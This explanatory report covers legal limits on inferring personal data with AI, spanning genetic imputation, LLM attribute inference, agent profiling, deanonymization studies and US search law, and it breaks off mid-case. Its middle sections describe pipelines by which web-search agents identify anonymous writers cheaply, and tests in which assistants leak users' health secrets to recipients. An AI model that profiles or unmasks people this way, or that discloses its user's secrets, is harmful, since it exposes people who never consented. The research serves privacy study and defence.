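# Do restrictions on collecting data reach what an AI model can infer from it?

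## What is the difference between collecting a fact and inferring it?

Collecting a fact about a person means obtaining it directly, by asking, observing, recording, demanding or buying it. Inferring it means working it out from other facts that were already collected. Privacy and surveillance laws limit who may obtain facts about a person, and on what terms. A hospital may not hand out a diagnosis, and police in the United States generally need a warrant before they can make a phone company give up a customer's location history. Insurers and detectives have always inferred things about people, but machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from large numbers of examples, makes it easy to do this to almost anyone who has left a little data behind. Legislators and courts disagree about whether a limit on collecting a fact still applies when a model can infer it.

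The problem is older than today's AI. In 2007 the company 454 Life Sciences was sequencing the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. According to MIT Technology Review's *James Watson's DNA Secrets Revealed or Not* (2007), Watson realised only after announcing the project that the world might learn which disease genes he carried. He asked the company to delete his results for APOE, a gene whose variants affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The genome came out in 2008 without those results.

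In a 2009 letter, Nyholt and colleagues showed that the deletion did not hide the gene. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so certain neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Anyone with a reference panel, a set of other people's complete sequences, can look up which APOE variants usually accompany the pattern Watson did publish and so predict what belongs in the gap. Geneticists call this imputation and routinely use it to fill in missing data. The informative markers were about 15,000 DNA letters from the masked site (Erlich and Narayanan, 2013, *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy*). After the letter, a further stretch of about two million DNA letters around the gene was removed from the published genome.

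Nobody had collected anything more from Watson. His own published DNA, together with the DNA of strangers, was enough.

### Collected, observed and inferred data

A woman who types her name and age into a form has provided those facts. The places her phone records and the purchases a shop records are observed data, perhaps gathered without her noticing. Provided and observed data are both collected data. Inferred data is a conclusion about her that someone has reached by reasoning from the collected data, whether or not it is true. *What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020), a study of European and Californian law, uses the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's definition of an inference as information "created through deduction or reasoning rather than mere observation or collection".

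A book chapter, *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World*, sorts personal data by how close its tie to the person is, from strong to weak, and inserts a fourth kind between the observed and the inferred:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Received | name, age, survey answers |
| Observed | steps per day, GPS coordinates, purchase history |
| Derived | credit ratios, customer profitability |
| Inferred | risk of future illness, life expectancy, credit risk score |

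A company produces both a credit ratio and a life expectancy, but the last two rows deserve separate treatment because the ratio follows from the figures by arithmetic, while the life expectancy is a prediction and may turn out wrong.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, already treats collected and inferred data differently. It lets people take data they have "provided" to one service and move it to another. Under the *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679, WP242 rev.01*, which the European Data Protection Board took over from an earlier advisory body, "provided" has a broad meaning that includes the heartbeat a wearable device records and raw smart-meter readings. The term does not include a health assessment or credit score that the company builds from such data, although the person can still ask to see it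 under a separate right of access.

The best-known commercial example comes from Charles Duhigg's book *The Power of Habit*, and Holder retells it. The retailer Target scored its female customers for pregnancy using their purchases of about 25 products, and it mailed coupons for baby clothes to a teenager in Minnesota. Her father complained to the store, then apologised a few days later after learning that she was pregnant. Target had observed her shopping and inferred her pregnancy. If the score had been wrong, she would have received the same coupons, and "pregnant" would still have been inferred data about her.

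### How a model reaches a conclusion about a stranger

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a language model, the kind behind chatbots, starts with the parameters set more or less at random. The developer feeds in a piece of text with the next word hidden, and the formula assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. After training, the model can run without the text. Its billions of parameters hold regularities of the text, such as how places, habits, jobs and turns of phrase go together, along with some passages of the text itself.

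Running the model is a separate step. Someone supplies new input, the parameters stay fixed, and the formula computes an output.

A model can infer a sensitive fact about someone who is not in its training data, as an invented example with a simpler model shows. Suppose 2 in 100 of a shop's customers are pregnant, but among past customers who bought a certain mix of lotion, vitamins and cotton wool the figure was 60 in 100. When a new customer buys that mix, the model estimates her chance of being pregnant at about 60%, though it has no record of her. If S stands for the sensitive fact and x for the permitted data, the shop has gone from P(S) = 0.02 to P(S | x) = 0.60, and the difference is what it learned from her purchase. The starting figure matters when judging claims about such systems, because a program that answered "not pregnant" for everyone would be right 98 times in 100 and would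 disclose nothing about anybody. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting the inputs of machine-learning systems, likewise argues that a test of leakage should count only what an attacker gains beyond population frequencies and ordinary guesswork.

Language models can infer facts that a text doesn't state. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a single Reddit post and asked where its writer lived. The post complained of a "nasty intersection" on the way to work and of waiting there for a "hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The writer had not named a city, but GPT-4 had learned the connection in training because many other people had written about hook turns and Melbourne together.

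Watson's case has the same parts. The reference panel served as the training data, his published genome was the new input, and his probable APOE variants were the output. Excluding Watson from the panel would not have protected him, since the method did not need his data there.

The data used to infer something about a person can also come from other people. The Icelandic company deCODE Genetics combined its DNA panel with the country's deep genealogical records. If two half-first cousins, who share just one grandparent, have a stretch of DNA in common, that grandparent very probably had it too, and enough pairs of relatives let the company piece together much of a genome. The method works only in narrow circumstances, mainly for people with many descendants. Erlich and Narayanan report that deCODE used it to infer genetic variants for 200,000 living people who had never given the company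 any DNA. In May 2013 Iceland's Data Protection Authority prohibited the technique until those people consented. The company already had its panel, whose members had volunteered, so the prohibition restricted the inference itself.

Individual consent does little to limit inference, because an inference can expose someone who was never asked, even if everyone who supplied the data agreed to share it. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Salomé Viljoen argues that companies gather data mostly to learn about populations, so a law that gives each person control over her own records leaves out the interests of everyone else to whom the results apply.

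This does not mean that a model can infer anything from any data. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes that belief, which draws on studies that claim to detect depression from the colours of people's social media pictures or sexual preference from their faces. Such studies tend to rely on correlation alone, with little explanation of why the data would be related to the trait. The accuracy of inferences varies greatly between attributes, and Watson's gene was easy to infer because the biology behind the correlation is well understood.

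### Three ways a barred fact can come out

A model can reproduce a memorised record, but only if the record was in its training data. If a web page in that data gave someone's name and home address, the model may later print the address when a user supplies the name. Published averages can also reveal information about individuals, though less directly. The geneticist Nils Homer and colleagues showed that the frequencies of DNA variants among a study's participants lean very slightly towards each participant's genome. Someone who has a person's DNA can add up these shifts over many positions to work out whether that person took part, and in a study of a disease, taking part can reveal a diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health responded by moving such statistics from public databases to restricted ones. Some geneticists thought this too harsh, since the method requires the target's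 DNA and a well-matched reference population.

A model can also infer an attribute from new input, as with the hook turn. In April 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could often identify where a photograph of a dimly lit bar or an ordinary street corner was taken. *Position* (2025) describes the episode and treats this as a different threat from leakage of training data, because the exposed person may be a bystander with no connection to the model or its user. By its count, only 5.8% of published work on privacy risks deals with this kind of indirect inference, and much of that work predates large language models.

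The remaining route is re-identification, which links a record without a name to the person it describes. When a Massachusetts state insurance body released hospital discharge data without names, it kept each patient's ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, looked up the same three items in the voter register and found the governor's hospital record. Erlich and Narayanan explain why these three items were enough by counting bits of information, each of which halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 310 million Americans takes log₂(310,000,000), or about 28.2 bits. On average, a ZIP code supplies 13.8 bits, the day and month of birth 8.5, the year of birth 6.3 and sex 1.0, for a total of 29.6. The combination identifies more than 60% of the population, but not everyone, because these figures are averages and people in crowded ZIP codes are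 harder to single out.

The routes call for different defences. Deleting a person's record before training stops the model from reciting it but doesn't stop the model from inferring an attribute from new input. Coarsening the data makes linking much harder. The US health privacy rules, in force since 2003, allow a data holder to release records with dates cut down to the year and ZIP codes to three digits. In a test on 15,000 records of Hispanic patients around Chicago, reduced in this way, researchers correctly identified two people. The rule worked well in this test, which covered only attackers who work from demographic details.

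### Where a restriction can attach

A legal restriction can apply when someone obtains data, when an organisation stores it or trains a model on it, when a model produces an output about a person, or when somebody uses that output. Much of the law applies early in this sequence. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) says data governance has focused on who holds a dataset and who may access it. It gives the example of a company that inferred the rhythms of a city's infrastructure from indirect traces without receiving the city's data. A rule restricting access to that data would not have prevented the inference.

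Rules also differ in what triggers them. A source rule depends on how the data was obtained. Holder finds several in California, whose privacy statute treats inferences as personal information but limits certain rights to information collected from the consumer. An information rule covers a kind of information however it was obtained, including by inference. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* notes that privacy laws in the United States, the European Union, Canada and China commonly single out sensitive types of data such as health, ethnicity or religion. Such a list is fully an information rule only if it also covers sensitive data that someone has inferred. A use rule restricts what people may do with information, whatever its source. For example, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act governs data about consumers when a reporting agency supplies it for decisions about matters such as credit, employment,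 insurance or housing.

A source rule against sequencing Watson's APOE gene without permission would still have allowed others to impute it. An information rule protecting his APOE status would have covered the imputed result too. A use rule would have let anyone work out his risk but barred insurers from using it to set his premium.

Source rules are the easiest to enforce, because obtaining data happens on a particular date and usually leaves a record. Information rules protect more, but without exceptions they would cover even a neighbour who sees a cot delivered next door and concludes that a baby is expected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a bank customer who gives her name and address for a loan, from which an AI agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. It classes the inference as personal data under both the GDPR and India's data protection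 act. It also argues that inferring a protected attribute unasked is unlawful in itself, because the customer was never told her data would be processed for that purpose, though the Indian regulator has yet to test this position. But the duties it proposes, like information rules in general, depend on someone being able to find the inference. A scoring model may respond to a customer's sex through dozens of correlated details without the system ever recording "female". A use rule on lending decisions could still apply to the result, provided that somebody examines the decisions.

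### Three cases

Most of the disputes over models and restricted data take one of three forms.

In the unlawful-data case, someone collects personal data illegally and trains a model on it. The collection breaks a source rule, and an authority can order the data destroyed. The model is harder to deal with. It may or may not contain records that someone could extract, but either way it works better because it was trained on them.

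In the inference case, the data is lawfully public or lawfully bought, and a model uses it to infer a fact that the model's user is not allowed to collect. For example, an employer that is legally barred from asking applicants about pregnancy might run a model on their public posts. Target's pregnancy coupons are a similar case, although no law barred Target from asking customers about pregnancy. Nobody breaks a source rule in these cases, so only an information rule or a use rule can protect people.

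In the purchase case, a government agency buys data that it would need a warrant to demand. A phone company may refuse to hand over a customer's location data until a judge signs an order, while a data broker sells similar data, gathered through apps, to any paying client. Lawyers call this commercially available information. The agency can avoid the warrant this way without using a model or inferring anything. If it then runs a model on the data to work out who attends which church or clinic, the inference case arises too. People have described practices of all three kinds as laundering, meaning that passing data through a seller or a model removes a restriction that should have stayed, but whether the word fits is disputed.

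## How much can models reconstruct from permitted data, and how accurately?

Models can infer some facts more reliably than others from data that anyone may hold. From ordinary text, they usually get the writer's sex right and often the city, but they do worse on income and family. They can also name the person behind some anonymous accounts. When a trait is rare, their wrong answers can outnumber the correct ones.

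### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

The best-known early experiment, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), used the Facebook likes, demographic profiles and psychological test results of more than 58,000 volunteers. The researchers condensed the likes into a smaller number of patterns and fitted a statistical model to predict each trait from them. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model distinguished them correctly in 88% of cases. The figure was 95% for African American and white users and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. These results apply to pairs known to contain one person from each group. Picking out the gay men in a whole population is much harder, because most of the men are straight.

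Income was harder to predict. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans. Their predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43, so they accounted for at most about 18% of the variation between people (0.43 squared). An advertiser could use such predictions to sort a mailing list, but they are a poor guide to any one person's salary.

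Both methods needed a large group of people whose answers for each trait the researchers already knew. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) avoided this by asking nine ready-made language models to guess eight attributes of the people behind 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments. The researchers labelled the profiles by hand, which took about 112 hours, and scored the guesses against the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, matched it 51% of the time.

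| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess matched the label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The income figure is based on only 40 labels. The location result is more impressive than the sex result, because random guessing gets sex right about half the time, while the model had to name a place without a list of options. Unlike GPT-4, the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model did the work at 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. The "hook turn" comment comes from this paper. The researchers invented it, modeling it on real comments, to avoid exposing anyone.

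### What conversations, messages and voices give away

People now tell chatbots things they would not post on a forum. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred details, and that one of its first three guesses was right for 94.3%. The second figure overstates how well the model did. For how often a person gets social or emotional support, the first guess was right only 39.6% of the time, and three guesses raised this to 81.1% largely because there were so few possible answers. Accuracy also varies with the subject. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking and found that two-thirds of its inferences about current residence earned a high score, but only 45% of those about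 family composition did.

Users are poor judges of what personal information their text reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts from which a model could infer one personal attribute. When asked which attribute it was, the participants did only slightly better than chance.

An AI assistant can also reveal its user's secrets to other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that remember details of the user's life and answer routine messages, such as a hotel's question about a booking. If the user has diabetes, the assistant may ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning the illness. In each of 950 test cases, a second model played the recipient and guessed the user's secret from the reply. The researchers then reran the case with the sensitive records removed and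 subtracted the correct guesses that still occurred. With ordinary instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol stated the secret outright in 10.3% of cases, but in a separate test of the same replies, the recipient's first guess was right in 35.8%. When the instructions told the assistant to protect privacy, outright disclosure fell to zero and correct guesses fell to 21%.

These rates are high partly because Huang and colleagues drew five replies for each case and recorded a leak if any of them revealed the secret. A single reply leaks less often. The users were also invented. On the other hand, the test covered only tasks that the assistant could complete without acting on the secret.

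Voice is a weaker source than text. For *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 22,064 audio clips, mostly from public lectures, and took the speakers' details from biographies and public records. They tested how well 13 models could infer eight attributes from the sound. The nine open-source models averaged 92.9% on gender, but only 30.5% on age, 25.9% on income and 14.5% on education. One of them, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, reached 61.2% on income but just 8.0% on social stratum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it can infer class from a voice. The comparison with random guessing used the best of the 13 models for each attribute, which also selects for luck.

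### From a name to a profile

An agent is a model that can take steps of its own, such as running web searches and reading the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built one that starts with a person's name and employer and keeps searching, using each new fact to decide what to look for next. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it returned an average of 96 statements per person in about 21 minutes, for less than $3. Of these, 93% were correct, so an average profile contained six or seven false statements. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct.

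Chen and colleagues chose academics because so much about them is online, and they describe the result as a worst case. They then repeated the test, using a different model, with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. One volunteer had shared pictures from cafés near work in one city, posted from another city at weekends and reviewed expensive restaurants. The agent worked out the weekly journey between the cities, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the person was, and the volunteer confirmed all of it.

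Such an agent collects as well as infers. It inferred the weekly journey, which no page stated, but an employer's name copied from a staff page is a collected fact. *Position* describes a purer case of collection, in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. A source rule against gathering certain data from the web would cover the cat's name but not obviously the journey.

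### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Re-identification experiments can be scored only if someone already knows who the anonymous people are. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, therefore started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to identify each person from what was left. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

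A second experiment worked in the opposite direction, starting with a known person's LinkedIn profile and searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for theirs. A model first condensed each account's posts into a short biography. Software then turned each biography into a list of numbers, with similar biographies getting similar lists, and picked the 100 accounts closest to the profile. One model chose the most likely of these, or none, and another checked the choice and gave it a confidence score, so the researchers could ignore matches below a chosen score.

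Precision is the share of names the attack gives that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people it correctly identifies. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the 987 people sought. Comparing biographies without the two checking models found 4.4%, and an adaptation of a well-known earlier attack, which had matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews, found 0.1%.

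How often a model can match a person's posts across forums depends heavily on how much that person has written. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum to the same users' posts in specialist ones, using only their opinions of films. Recall was 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both kinds of forum and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

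Interviews are also vulnerable to re-identification. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four of the scientists had described published work, and a model with web search matched six of these to particular publications. Each match took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Li told Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had identified nine.

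Scientists are easy targets because their work is public and distinctive. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. To test accuracy against known identities, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They blocked search results from the forum where they had found these people. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews.

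The models' confidence ratings also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names the model marked as high-confidence. An attacker who has thousands of transcripts and doesn't care whom he exposes can discard the doubtful names.

### Why this became easier

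Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people who had both shared their likes and answered a questionnaire, and the Netflix attack needed ratings already arranged in columns. A language model has already learned the relevant connections from general text, so its user can paste in any available prose and needs no labelled examples of the trait.

Web search helps models identify more people. Wen and Li ran some of the same models with and without it. Kimi K3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, gave a correct high-confidence name for 39.4% of interviews with search and 12.3% without, and its precision hardly changed. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models picked it 91% of the time, so the main obstacle was finding the right page.

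Newer models also identify people more accurately. Of 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini (released April 2025) named the right person in 42%, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) in 95%. The comparison exaggerates the trend because the older model was small and cheap.

A patient investigator could have noticed most of the clues that models find. Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is the lower price, and that pseudonyms once protected people because unmasking everybody took too much work to be worthwhile.

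### How an accurate model can be mostly wrong

Suppose 2% of a million people have a medical condition. A model flags 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags (27%) are right. The model is still right about 949,000 people, so its maker could truthfully advertise 94.9% accuracy. As in the pregnancy example, a program that flagged nobody would score higher, at 98%. For nine in ten flags to be right at the same catch rate, the model could wrongly flag only about 2,000 healthy people, so its false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.2%.

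The flags are still valuable to whoever holds them. A flagged person's chance of having the condition is 27% instead of 2%, and an employer who wanted to avoid the cost of sick workers might well reject all 67,000 flagged people.

The same arithmetic governs re-identification, since many anonymous writers have no counterpart in whatever list of names the attacker is searching. Lermen and colleagues give the formula:

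Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the list. Among those targets, TPR is the share the attack identifies correctly and FMR is the share to whom it gives the wrong name. FPIR is the share of targets without a match to whom it gives a name anyway. Most of the paper's experiments assume that every target has a match (π = 1). One experiment on Reddit accounts varied π, and the paper calculates that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack would identify 9% of those with a match at 90% precision.

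That estimate holds only if the attack wrongly names no more than about one in a million of the people who have no match, and the experiment included only 5,000 such people. The attack presumably made no such errors at its strictest setting, but zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, fewer than two in a hundred of the names it gave would be right. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is noisy when matches are rare.

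Lawmakers have to decide whether a law on inferred data protects the 49,000 people the model flagged by mistake. If it covers only true facts, they have no claim, although they may lose a job or pay a higher premium just like the people it flagged correctly. A company could also defend itself by citing its error rate, and to prove a breach a regulator would have to find out who really has the condition. If the law covers any conclusion about a person, true or false, it protects both groups. But a woman whom an insurer has wrongly marked as ill can still correct the record only by telling the insurer about her health, which the limit on collecting data was meant to spare her.

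A wrong name does a different kind of harm, because it attributes one person's words to another. Wen and Li looked at interviews where the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else. In 81.6% of them, it named a specific, unconnected person.

### What the tests leave out

Some of these experiments had no confirmed facts to check the answers against. Staab and colleagues used labels that people assigned after careful reading, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a human reader. It cannot show whether a model infers things that people miss, because there was no label where the readers found nothing. The matches in the real interviews depend on researchers comparing transcripts with publications by hand, and Lermen and colleagues rejected two of their agent's 11 names because the transcripts contradicted them.

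The artificial interviews in *AgentDoxx* solve this problem. A language model wrote them from facts already on the web, and about half of those facts were stated or hinted at in the finished text. Human judges could not tell the interviews from real ones. However, every artificial interviewee had a public trail to find, and many real interviewees don't. Wen and Li caution against treating their figures as the risk to the general population.

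The people in the other experiments were also unusual, because forum users who link to their LinkedIn pages evidently don't much mind being found. Lermen and colleagues accept that this probably inflates their recall, but they expect the rate of false matches to hold for ordinary users, since a well-calibrated attack should not make more wrong guesses about them. That assumes the model's confidence falls when its evidence is thin, which isn't true of every model. When Wen and Li took web search away from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, it marked a larger share of its names as high-confidence, and 55% of the names it marked "very high" were correct, down from 99%.

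A model may also have seen the test material during training. Staab and colleagues checked for this and found that the models could repeat only a few common web addresses and quotations from the Reddit comments. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most training data, but point out that their results improved when the models spent more effort on reasoning, which recall alone would not explain. In *AgentDoxx*, recall clearly played a part. Three models named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without web access. In some interviews, Kimi K3 had searched for the right name before any result had shown it. When Wen and Li reran those interviews with search switched off, the model still got 81% of them right, so taking down the web pages about those people would not have kept it from naming them.

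## Does the US Constitution treat an inference as a search?

The US Supreme Court has never held that drawing an inference from information the government already holds is itself a search. But it has refused to excuse an intrusive way of gathering data merely because the data revealed little until an officer drew an inference from it. So if police use a model to infer someone's religion or illness, the constitutional objection depends mostly on how they got the model's input data.

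### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It binds only the government, so an insurer or data broker acting for itself cannot violate it. Police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. A judge or magistrate may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence, and the warrant must specify what the police may search. An act that is neither a search nor a seizure requires no warrant or suspicion, so lawyers often dispute which acts count as one.

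Courts once identified searches mainly by looking for a trespass. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967). Agents had recorded a man's calls with a listening device on the outside of a telephone booth, and the Court found a search even though they never entered the booth. Under the test that grew out of the case, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

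People usually lose that expectation when they hand information to someone else. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and took the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled from his home telephone.

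Under the third-party doctrine, the Constitution lets police get a customer's bank records without a warrant, and the Supreme Court has never limited what police may infer from them. A year of card payments may point to her church, psychiatrist or political party, even though she never told the bank about them.

### A beeper and a heat camera

In 1980 an informant told the Drug Enforcement Administration that three men had ordered 50 gallons of ether from him to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With his consent, agents replaced one of the cans with their own, which contained a beeper, a radio transmitter they could track with a receiver. Over the next few months they followed the ether through several houses and two storage facilities to a house in Taos, New Mexico. They kept their distance to avoid being noticed and relied on the signal to establish that the can was still inside.

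In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents tracked a can of ether with a hidden beeper that sent out only pulses, from which they inferred that the ether was in a house. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a search because it told the agents something about the inside of a home that they could not have observed from outside. Planting the beeper was not a search, since it conveyed no information until someone monitored it. Using it to trace the ether to a storage facility was not a search either, because the signal did not show which locker held the can. The agents found the locker by walking through the public parts of the building and smelling ether. They were again inferring what was in a private space, but from something anyone could have smelled.

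The U.S. Supreme Court considered the government's case for inference most fully in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon, under the hot lamps used for indoor growing. At 3:20 one morning, they scanned the building from a car in the street with a thermal imager, which turns heat into a picture. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. The agents used the scan, informants' tips and utility bills to get a warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

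The Court held, five to four, that the scan was a search. Under Justice Scalia's rule, the government searches a home when it uses technology to learn something about the interior that it could otherwise have learned only by entering, at least if the technology is "not in general public use".

The government and the four dissenters replied that the imager had measured only heat on the outside of the walls and that the agents had deduced the rest. Scalia answered that their reasoning would also permit through-wall radar or ultrasound, since someone has to interpret those images too. He called their argument a "novel proposition that inference insulates a search" and pointed out that the police in *Karo* had inferred the can's position from a signal.

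A footnote in the same opinion shows that the Court does not regard inference itself as suspect, though that phrase, read alone, suggests it does. Justice Stevens, dissenting, had complained that the majority misread his point, which was that an inference cannot *be* a search and that it would be "quite absurd" to describe the officers' thoughts as one. Scalia replied that if Stevens meant only that an inference is not a search, "we certainly agree". The unlawful act in *Kyllo* was the measurement, and all nine justices joined an opinion accepting that a conclusion alone is not a search.

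Stevens also thought the exception for technology in general public use was perverse, because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment spreads. His objection is stronger now that anyone can ask a chatbot where a photograph was taken. Police who used the same chatbot to learn about the inside of a home could invoke the exception, though the Supreme Court has not decided whether running a model counts as using the kind of technology Scalia had in mind.

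### Adding up lawful observations

A year before *Karo*, in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court allowed police to use a beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin, because anyone could have watched the car on the public roads. The Court added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever made much wider surveillance possible.

That reservation became important when police in Washington, DC, fitted a satellite tracker to a Jeep belonging to the wife of Antoine Jones, whom they suspected of dealing drugs. They had a warrant but installed the device a day late and in the wrong jurisdiction, Maryland, then tracked the Jeep for 28 days, according to Welty's *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*. Prosecutors used its trips to a stash house to tie Jones to a conspiracy, and he received a life sentence, according to the Congressional Research Service's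 *United States v. Jones*.

The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the evidence on reasoning that became known as the mosaic theory. The court said that a stranger might see any one of a month's journeys but nobody sees them all, and that the full set shows habits and relationships that no single journey does. Under this theory, observations that are each lawful can together amount to a search. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in *US v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that attaching the tracker was a trespass. Five justices, in two separate opinions, would have found that the long-term tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

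The mosaic theory is the closest American constitutional law has come to treating inference as a search. It holds that a set of observations deserves more protection than its parts because of what an observer can infer from the whole. But the five justices objected to the tracking, and did not have to decide whether police may combine and analyse a month of sightings that other people lawfully made.

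Orin Kerr, a law professor, wrote the theory's best-known critique in a 2012 article. He argued that courts had always examined police conduct one step at a time, asking whether each step was a search. Under a theory that adds up steps, officers need a way to know which observation will turn the series into a search, and the opinions in *Jones* did not provide one.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up part of that problem in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores around Detroit obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone records from wireless companies by court order, without a warrant. The records showed which masts his phone had connected to and when. They gave 12,898 location points, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018). Each point placed him only within an area of one-eighth of a square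 mile to four square miles.

The government argued that such rough data could not put Carpenter at the scene of a robbery. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, replied, quoting *Kyllo*, that inference does not insulate a search, and noted that investigators could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of his movements. ZwillGen's *Summary of Supreme Court's Decision in Carpenter v. United States* (2018) lists these inferences among the Court's reasons for protecting the records. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because people cannot take part in modern life without a phone and do not "share" their movements with the phone company in any ordinary sense.

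Inference thus supported Carpenter's case by showing how much the records would reveal, but the search took place when the government accessed them. The Court held that accessing seven days of records was a search and declined to say whether accessing fewer would be.

### Chatrie and the two hours

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed only that he had come from the direction of a church, apparently talking on a phone. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which is used to identify phones that were in a given place. It ordered Google to check its Location History service for phones within 150 metres of the credit union. The service logged users' positions about every two minutes, usually to within 20 metres.

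The warrant had three steps:

| Step | What Google handed over | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nameless location records inside the circle, for one hour | 19 |
| 2 | Nameless records inside and outside the circle, for two hours | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

The officers chose who went forward to the next step, and the warrant gave them almost no criteria. They first asked for the fuller data on all 19 people and cut the list only because Google insisted. One of the final three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately after it.

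The trial judge considered the warrant plainly unlawful but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, said there had been no search, and the full court split seven to seven on that point when it reheard the case. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that there had been a search. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

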